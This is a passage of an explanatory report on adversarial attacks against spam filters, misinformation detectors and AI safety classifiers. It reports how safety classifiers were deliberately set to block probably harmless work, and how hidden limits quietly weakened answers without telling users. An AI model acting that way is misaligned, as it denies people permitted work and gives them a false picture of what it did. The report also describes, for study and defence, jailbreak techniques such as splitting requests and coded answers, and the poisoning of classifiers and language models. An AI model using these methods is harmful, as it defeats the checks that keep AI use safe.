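| Five rounds, fixed attacker | 52–54 | 63–67 |
| Five rounds, adapting attacker | 60–61 | 69–70 |

The adapting attacker produced the best classifier in every comparison, including on fakes from a model the classifier had never encountered. This is the most direct indication that the method can carry over to misinformation. But when the classifiers were given evidence, the adapting attacker improved results by only 3 to 5 points over the better of the two alternatives, while adding the evidence improved them by 8 or 9. Without evidence, five rounds against a fixed attacker left the classifier barely better than guessing.

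Even the best result is poor by the standards of spam filtering. A score of 70 means the classifier ranks a fake article above a real one about 30 percent of the time. In Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam experiment, the equivalent error was 0.02 percent with fresh training data. The fake articles were an unusually hard test, because each kept the style and most of the content of a real one.

The classifier also needs related coverage to benefit from retrieval. Retrieved articles raised its score by 9 to 11 points when they had more wording in common with the story under test, but made no difference when they had little. A false report about an event that nobody else has covered is therefore likely to remain difficult to detect, however many rounds of training the classifier has had. Ma and colleagues used only one dataset and did not measure how much results varied between repeated runs,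 so the smaller differences may not replicate.

### Attack or drift?

A classifier can also fail because the news has changed. If it was trained before a pandemic, its training data won't include the diseases, drugs and officials that later appear in both true and false stories. This concept drift looks the same as a successful attack in a platform's statistics, because both increase errors. Researchers can test for the two separately by running the same classifier on familiar articles reworded without changing their facts, and then on unaltered articles from a new source.

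In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested SheepDog, a classifier that other researchers had trained on articles rewritten in the style of different publishers. Its F1 score was 90 percent on ordinary political news and fell to 78 percent when a language model changed the articles' emotional tone. An ordinary classifier's score fell from 81 to 60 percent, so training against one kind of rewriting seems to have given some protection against another.

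SheepDog did even worse on unaltered articles from a different collection of political news. It scored 66 percent, a drop of 24 points, which was twice the drop caused by the attack. Changing the tone of the new articles lowered its score further, to 60 percent. However, the second collection counted satire and propaganda as fake, so part of the drop may reflect a different definition rather than different news. The comparison also doesn't measure drift over time, and the first test used only 90 articles.

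A platform that retrains on attacks may therefore be fixing the smaller problem. It needs to train on new true stories as well as new false ones, just as spam filters needed new legitimate mail.

Adversarial training can also create false positives. When Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote celebrity news in a neutral tone, SheepDog labelled 93 percent of the real stories fake, while an ordinary classifier mislabelled 45 percent. The researchers' own system rewrites every article in a neutral tone before judging it. It scored between 84 and 88 percent on political news rewritten in other publishers' styles, which it had not trained on. But it uses a much larger language model than SheepDog, so the training method may not fully explain its score.

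### Detecting machine-written text

Some developers try to detect whether a machine wrote a text rather than whether it is true. Training labels are then easy to produce, because researchers know which texts they generated. But even a perfect detector would not be a misinformation classifier, because it would flag accurate articles written by machines and miss false ones written by people.

An early example is Grover, a model that could both generate and detect news articles, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). It distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the best other detector. The result suggested that a generator is good at detecting its own writing, but this helps less when people can choose among many generators and edit the output.

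Later detectors were trained against a program that rewrites the text. One, described by Hu, Chen and Ho in 2023, learns alongside a paraphrasing program. It is also called RADAR but is unrelated to the fake-news classifier. It outperformed earlier detectors against a paraphraser it had not trained with.

*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) updates the attacker and detector together in a similar way. With 32 training examples, its detector was 99.5 percent accurate on a benchmark, against 88 percent for the 2023 detector and 86 percent for an ordinary classifier. With 64 examples, the three scored 99.8, 99.1 and 99.4 percent. Training against an attacker helped greatly when data was scarce, but 32 more examples brought the ordinary classifier to nearly the same accuracy.

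Accuracy combines missed machine text with false accusations, which have very different consequences. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by machines, with a detector that catches 99 percent of the machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The university accuses 99 guilty students and 9 innocent ones. If most of the guilty students learn to disguise their text and the detector catches only 20 of them, the university still accuses the same 9 innocent students, who are now nearly a third of the accused. Successful evasion therefore makes each accusation less reliable, even if the false-positive rate stays the same.

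The people wrongly flagged may also belong disproportionately to one group. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly marked, on average, 61 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Those detectors are now old, but the result shows why a low error rate across all writers isn't enough.

In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, February 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing. Their main example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. It later reopened, claiming it could adequately separate human from AI submissions, but Schneier and Sanders say nobody knows how long or how well this will work. Their pessimism is a judgment,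 since they give no error rates.

They also argue that much use of AI is harmless or even fair, since wealthy people have long paid others to help them write. For outlets that want only human work, they suggest accepting submissions only from authors the editors trust. This is similar to how email providers use sender reputation, and would probably make it harder for unknown writers to get published.

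## Can attackers corrupt a filter that learns from them?

Spam filters and misinformation detectors learn from messages, posts and reports that strangers supply. Attackers can therefore supply part of the training data and choose it to make the filter misclassify messages or posts. Experiments show that a small amount of this poisoning can do serious damage. In most documented cases at email providers, attackers simply cast false votes on which messages were spam.

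### Eight kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks on learning systems by three properties. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined the scheme and applied it to spam filters.

| Property | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker changes the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the filter already makes |
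| Aim | Integrity: unwanted mail gets through (false negatives) | Availability: the filter blocks legitimate mail (false positives) |
| Specificity | Targeted: one message or a few | Indiscriminate: any message in a broad class |

The three properties are independent, so they combine into eight kinds of attack. Ordinary evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity. Poisoning is causative and can target integrity or availability. To get spam through, an attacker might first send harmless messages containing the words of a planned sales pitch, so that the filter already associates those words with legitimate mail when the campaign starts. To block legitimate mail, the attacker puts ordinary words into spam so that the filter learns to associate them with spam.

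Barreno and colleagues also warned in 2006 that an attacker can shift a continuously trained filter gradually enough that the change is hard to notice. Suppose a provider releases a new version every week as long as its accuracy is no more than half a percentage point below the previous version's. The filter could pass every check and still lose 26 points in a year. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

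### Making a filter block honest mail

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a causative attack on availability against SpamBayes, a free word-counting filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week on all its users' mail, and an attacker who can get some messages into that training data. They assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers, and that the organisation correctly labels every attack message as spam.

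In the earlier naive Bayes example, the filter blocked an honest invoice because spammers trying to evade it had used the same ordinary words too often. Here the attacker causes such false positives on purpose. Users who keep finding real mail in the spam folder may switch the filter off, and a company might want to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer.

With 101 attack messages (about 1 percent) in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. But the attack messages were extremely long. At 2 percent of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A length limit would have caught this version, though the researchers say an attacker could adjust the attack.

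The researchers also targeted individual messages the victim was expecting. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 messages and assumed the attacker could guess 30 percent of the words in the expected message. This changed how the filter classified 60 percent of the 20 target messages.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how each new message affects accuracy before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one filter on a small sample of existing mail and another on the same sample plus the new message, then tests both on other messages with known labels. If adding the message causes unusually many mistakes, RONI leaves it out of the training data. The samples have to be small because one message would hardly change a filter trained on 10,000.

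In the fuller test of 2010, Barreno and colleagues used three sets of 100 training messages, each with 100 test messages. They also measured the effect of 50 ordinary messages to find out how much change was normal. The program rejected a new message if

change in accuracy < median normal change − 3 × standard deviation

on either spam or legitimate mail. The table shows results for mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1 percent. SpamBayes marks a message "unsure" when its score falls between two thresholds.

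| Training | Legitimate mail passed | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Weaker attack, no RONI | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Stronger attack, no RONI | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Either attack, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 87% |

RONI rejected every attack message in these tests. Without it, the attacks raised the share of spam blocked from 80 percent to 98 or 99 percent, so a provider that watched only that figure would have thought the filter had grown stronger.

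RONI was much less effective against attacks on a single message that the attacker expected. It rejected only 7 percent of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25 percent when the attacker knew them all. Even with that 25 percent rejected, the filter blocked 66 percent of the targets and marked another 13 percent as unsure. RONI checks for damage using past mail, so it can't reliably detect damage to a message that hasn't arrived yet.

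The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It rejected about 3 percent of ordinary messages and made training roughly 100 times slower, so a ten-minute update would take nearly 17 hours. Barreno and colleagues warn that it might also reject a new kind of spam because it looks different from earlier spam, which could keep the filter from learning the attacks that retraining is meant to cover. They did not measure how often this happens.

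Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's thresholds, because the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never blocked legitimate mail, but it marked almost all spam as unsure.

Another option is to run several different filters and give more weight to those that have made fewer mistakes. For some versions of this method, the combined filter's error rate approaches that of the best single filter, whatever the attacker does, so an attacker has to beat the whole set. But this doesn't help if all the filters share a weakness, and the provider still needs correct labels to score them.

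### False votes

The SpamBayes attack was a laboratory demonstration. Mason (2008), the creator of SpamAssassin, wrote in a mailing-list post titled *interesting paper* that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks. Spammers could more easily mislead a filter by voting on whether messages were spam, which webmail providers let users do.

*Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) described a Microsoft lawsuit over one such scheme. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of the main defendant had argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them out of the junk folder.

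Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider in *Spam or ham?* (2011). Spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam", which delayed the provider in blocking their computers. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million suspicious accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent. If that is the share of honest accounts wrongly suspected, a provider with 100 million honest users would suspect 170,000 of them. Ignoring a suspicious account's votes would therefore be safer than closing the account.

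Gmail also faced at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" votes between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, does not say how much spam got through as a result.

False reports can also make a filter block innocent people. Bursztein describes attackers who report competitors' content as abusive or use reports for revenge. Some add fake likes to innocent people's posts, hoping the platform will punish the posters. He advises platforms to check whether feedback is genuine and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

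He also recommends limiting how much any user or small group can contribute to the training data. Suppose 200 established users report a message as spam, and a spammer's 1,000 new accounts vote that it is legitimate. If every vote counts equally, the spammer wins by five to one. If a new account's vote counts for 0.05 of an established user's, the spammer's votes total 50 and the message stays blocked.

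Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, a vendor's description of its own product, says that weighting reports by the reporter's reputation lets the service judge a message from the first few reports. This weighting is therefore one of the few safeguards that need not slow a filter down. Hijacked accounts weaken it because the attacker also gets the owner's good reputation.

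### Learning which attempts got through

Attackers can also learn from the filter's decisions. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, sent himself the same message 10,000 times with different random words added, then trained a second filter on the copies that got through. Random words seldom help a spammer, but he used this feedback to find the ones that did.

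The method fails if the spammer can't tell which messages arrived. Atwood explains in *POPFile vs. POPFile* that an image loaded from the web can reveal this by contacting the sender's server when someone opens the message. Microsoft's Outlook Express began blocking such images from unknown senders by default in 2004. That removes one source of feedback, but a spammer can still open a test account with the same provider.

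Bursztein recommends giving as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and limiting how often anyone can test the filter. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts, each based on the result of the last. At one attempt per second, this takes 17 minutes, but if each result arrives an hour late, it takes about six weeks. An attacker who can usefully test 100 variations at once, from 100 accounts, cuts that to about ten hours. Delays therefore work best with strict limits on new accounts, though Bursztein says these limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and internet addresses.

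Some feedback to attackers is unavoidable, because anyone who uses an AI model can see whether it answered, and honest senders need to know when a filter has blocked their mail.

### Poisoning a safety classifier

Developers of safety classifiers use a method called rapid response to learn from new jailbreaks. When one gets through, a language model writes variants of it and the developers retrain the classifier on them. Huang, Chang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could corrupt this method, which they say Anthropic's safeguards use (*Rapid Poison*, 2026). They built their own version with Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the labels or the harmless training examples.

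Some of the submitted jailbreaks made Gemini produce misleading training examples. Gemini generated about three examples from each jailbreak, so 18 jailbreaks were enough to poison 1 percent of a 6,000-example training set. In one test, the retrained classifier blocked 98 percent of harmless questions about professional law, up from almost none. The false-positive rate averaged 78 percent for five targeted subjects, compared with about 5 percent for other subjects.

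A limit on the overall false-positive rate could miss this kind of damage. If law questions make up 1 percent of traffic, blocking nearly all of them raises the overall rate by only about one percentage point. In other tests, the classifier missed up to 96 percent of harmful requests that contained a signal the attacker had chosen.

The researchers tried two defences. A language model that screened jailbreaks missed 10 percent of the poisoned ones, and 24 percent of the type hardest to detect. It also wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the clean ones. Replacing Gemini with a model trained to resist prompt injection worked much better, reducing the false-positive rate on law questions from 98 percent to zero. But the test used fixed attacks, and other researchers have beaten that model with adaptive ones.

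Huang and colleagues suggest that such a loop can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoning all at once. Their success with the second defence gives some reason to think the conflict is less strict. The experiment also doesn't show that Anthropic's working system has the same weakness, since that system may include other checks.

Adding clean data weakens a poisoning attack on a word-counting filter, because the filter's scores depend on the share of messages that contain a word. It may not protect a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to corrupt models of four sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more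 than their share when the researchers fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests. These models were not filters, but many safety classifiers are fine-tuned language models, so limiting an attacker to a small percentage of the data may not be enough to protect them.

Votes can corrupt a language model too. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in the laboratory that one user's prompts and votes could teach a small model false facts without noticeably lowering its general test scores. In the main tests, the attacker supplied 10 percent of the training examples, far more than one person could at a large provider. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers reversed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the labels used to train a model that scores answers. The model became worse at judging safety but remained good at judging ordinary conversation, so a general quality test could miss this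 damage too.

Even honest votes can mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. It therefore uses predicted votes only as one factor in ranking possible answers, not as a direct training target.

### What a safe loop costs

Vetting labels takes people about two hours per threat in Sangfor's loop. They also have to check any variants that a program generates, because the jailbreaks in Huang and colleagues' experiment were genuine and only the variants generated from them were misleading. Correct labels would not have stopped the SpamBayes attack, so a provider also needs to test how new data changes the filter.

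That requires a trusted test set that attackers can't influence. It should include legitimate examples from many subjects, with a separate false-positive limit for each, because poisoning may affect only one subject. Bursztein also recommends running the new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic to see where their decisions differ. Doing this for a day delays every update by a day. Clean examples are also useful after training, because many of the methods for detecting or repairing a poisoned model in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) depend on a small clean set.

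Delaying feedback doesn't slow retraining, but honest users wait longer to learn about mistakes and get them corrected.

A provider can roll back to an earlier version of the filter in minutes if it has kept one. But if poisoning began in March and the provider notices in June, returning to February's filter discards three months of defences. The provider must also remove the poisoned examples from its archive, or the next round of training will bring the problem back. To remove them without discarding the whole archive, it needs a record of where each example came from. Continuing to train on clean data is unreliable, since Souly and colleagues found that this weakened the poison's effect only slowly.

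A provider can reduce these delays by separating blocking from learning. Reports from trusted users could trigger a temporary block on copies of a message within minutes, while the message waits to be vetted for the training data. A mistaken block would affect only that message and would be easy to reverse. But an attacker who rewords every copy would still get through until the filter was retrained, and a campaign that lasts a few hours would be over by then.

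## What happened when AI safety classifiers were attacked and patched?

Since 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has published several accounts of attacks on its safety classifiers and the changes that followed. The classifiers became harder to bypass, but much of the improvement seems to have come from redesigning them rather than training them on more attacks. When Anthropic had to patch one quickly in June 2026, the new version also blocked more harmless requests.

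### Training from a written list

An email provider can collect millions of spam messages, but few people ask an AI model how to make a chemical weapon, and a developer can't wait for enough such requests to train a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead generate training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes high-school chemistry and common medicines, while forbidden content includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

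A language model without safety training writes requests that cover both lists and then answers them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and an automated red team writes more attacks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless messages to reduce false positives. They can cover a new danger before anyone attacks by editing the list and generating new examples.

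They use this data to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

### A strong prototype and a practical one

To test the method, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

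The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful attacker used several jailbreaks to get fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps and couldn't retry, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6 percent.

But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computing. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95 percent of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers.

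Human attackers spent the thousands of hours on the prototype, while the 0.38 percent is for the practical version, which was tested only with automated tools. People often quote the two figures together as if they described the same system.

### Reading the answer with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces of text. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question, and the classifier that checked the answers wasn't given the question.

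These attacks also made the model perform worse, because it had to decode and disguise text while answering. On a test of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another lowered it to 32 percent. Counting successful jailbreaks can therefore overstate what an attacker gains, though a better disguise might lower accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. They used the same kind of classifier that had been reading requests and showed it the answers too, without training it specially for this. Attackers then found fewer than half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt. Part of the gain may come from size, because the exchange classifier was larger than the one that had been reading the answers.

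Two more versions reduced the cost. The table shows the results for all four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts by attackers | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
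| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak. If that version were no stronger than the first, there would be about a 15 percent chance of a gap at least this large, according to a standard test that treats the discoveries as independent. Together, the three newer versions had 8 serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress. The comparison is still imperfect because the versions protected different models and the researchers changed the questions and payments along the way.

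Attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the first version, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the second, after 100 hours. They found none against the last two, although outside experts later succeeded against the two-stage version with a lot of effort and automated tools. About 1,736 hours of attack on the final version produced one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find.

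In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 percent of traffic with the first version to 0.05 percent with the final version. The two versions in between refused slightly less than the final one. The paper compares the final rate with the earlier study's 0.38 percent, which makes the drop look larger.

The fall in computing cost is much clearer. The two-stage version uses a small classifier to screen everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one. The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds up weighted numbers from inside the AI model, much as logistic regression adds up weights for words. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed those numbers while writing its answer. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

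z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Here z is the sum that a classifier converts into a score. If z is 2 for the probe (a score of 0.88) and −1 for the classifier (0.27), the combined z is 0.65 and the combined score is 0.66. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one often fails against the other. Ball and colleagues' main impossibility proof doesn't cover the probe, because it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals.

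In this case, attacks strengthened the defence by showing its designers what information the classifiers lacked. More training examples would have barely helped a classifier that received coded answers without the questions. Similarly, retraining couldn't help Dinan and colleagues' classifier until it received the earlier messages in a conversation.

### Learning from one example

A year passed between those two papers, but developers need to respond faster to a jailbreak already in use. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a classifier could learn from very few examples. Huang and colleagues later poisoned this method.

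The researchers took six known jailbreak strategies and assumed the developer had caught one successful example of each. For each strategy, a language model tried up to 1,000 times to write similar jailbreaks with other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained a classifier on these variants and an equal number of harmless messages, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

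The retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same six strategies by 99.6 percent. Against altered versions of the strategies, such as a different code for hiding a request, it cut the success rate by 93.6 percent. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead of using the generated variants, 12 percent of attacks across both tests still worked, compared with about 1.3 percent when they used all the variants. Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly.

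The altered versions that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" were all variations on one of the six strategies the classifier had trained on, so we can't tell from the study how well it would handle a new one. Sangfor's guardrail provides better evidence on that, and it improved only modestly on a threat it had not yet trained on.

Like any retraining loop, rapid response depends on noticing which attacks got through. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, but they warn that this may not be enough where one answer can cause serious harm. They think rapid response suits dangers that require a long series of requests, because the developer then has time to step in.

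### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organisations, with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable's classifiers sent certain requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These requests were about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. A user whose harmless request triggers a classifier therefore still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

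Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported. It also said the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Separately, Anthropic disputed an alleged bypass that someone had posted online, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny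 Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, it called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them without any bypass. In its later tests, several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass worked but gave an attacker very little. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it had an obvious interest in getting the ban lifted.

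Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique while working with the government, which lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

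The false positives probably rose because the attack resembled legitimate work. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which programmers do routinely. With an activity this common, even a small rise in the false-positive rate affects many people. The encoding trick was easier for Hotmail to filter because legitimate senders rarely used it.

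The 99 percent figure is good evidence that the classifier now stops an attack it has already seen. It doesn't show how the classifier handles altered versions of the technique, as Peng and colleagues' second test did, or how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests, so readers can't tell whether the patch made new attacks harder.

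### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the dispute by saying that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a request for help with a cyberattack scores 0.9, and a disguise lowers this to 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.2 still blocks it. The lower threshold also blocks a legitimate debugging request that scores 0.3, and a better disguise that lowers the attack's score to 0.1 gets past both filters. The margin added by lowering the threshold forces attackers to find a better disguise, but it also causes more false positives for legitimate users.

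In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as breaking into a system to test it. They should allow harmless uses such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk work, falls between these and includes searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of this work, but it blocks a large share as part of the margin.

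On this account, the Amazon researchers got into the margin but didn't reach anything dangerous. The patch therefore made Fable 5 stricter about work that Anthropic itself considers low-risk. That may have been a reasonable way to get the model back, but it probably did little to stop serious attackers.

The boundary also moves as other models improve. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, so a request that should be blocked this year may be harmless next year. This is a kind of concept drift, and the classifier has to be retrained to keep up with it even if attackers do nothing new.

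### How serious is a jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic had disagreed about how much one jailbreak mattered, and the industry had no agreed way to settle it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
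| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

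Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. The technique in the Amazon report would presumably score 0 too, since Anthropic says other models could do everything in the report.

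The scale separates how often an attack works from what the attacker gets from it, which a success rate combines. Its weak point is that the most important criterion requires a judgment about what other tools can do, and developers have an incentive to conclude that other tools can do the same. Independent tests would make the scores more convincing.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports around the clock. The reports provide labelled attacks for the retraining loop, but only from attackers willing to tell Anthropic what they found.

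### Several layers

In its June statement, Anthropic says it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It argues that safeguards should make narrow jailbreaks the normal result and universal ones very expensive. Besides classifiers, its defences include training the model to refuse, limiting who can use the most dangerous abilities, and monitoring traffic so that staff can shut down an attack that gets through.

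In Sharma and colleagues' study, each added layer stopped most of the harmful answers that had got past the previous one. On a sample of their attackers' prompts, a model with safety training alone gave harmful answers about 14 percent of the time. Adding a classifier on the requests reduced this to 2 percent, and adding a second one on the answers reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the attackers had written those prompts for one particular system, and the later attacks that beat both classifiers show that an attacker can design a single prompt to get through several layers.

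Anthropic began keeping all customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admitted that this strained its relations with customers. It later eased the rule. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about the model's September 2026 update, says eligible customers can use the updated model with no data retention until a new system is ready that stores the data under the customer's own control.

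Many users also complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement. Another complaint concerned limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models, which weaken the model's help without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Hidden limits give attackers less feedback, as Bursztein recommends, but users can't report a false positive if they don't know it happened.

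### Loosening the filter again

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then narrowed the block in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85 percent.

In this round, Anthropic rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This did not require a new attack. Fable 5 now answers more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design to a weaker model (by then Claude Opus 5), so it remains unsuitable for most professional research in biology.

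The 85 percent drop counts all fallbacks, whether or not the block was a mistake, and a developer could get a similar drop by raising the threshold. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses or how well it resists jailbreaks. The July update came with a figure for the attack it blocked, but none for the harmless requests it flagged.

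Fable 5.1 followed in September with 60 percent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic says this is partly because the model may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, so within three months Anthropic had decided to allow much of the behaviour that led to the emergency patch.

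In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Mythos models have fewer safeguards than Fable models, so the test might have revealed more about the model's abilities than about Fable's classifiers. But AISI had earlier compared two models by how long experts needed to find a jailbreak, and Anthropic's accounts of the July and August updates lack this kind of evidence.
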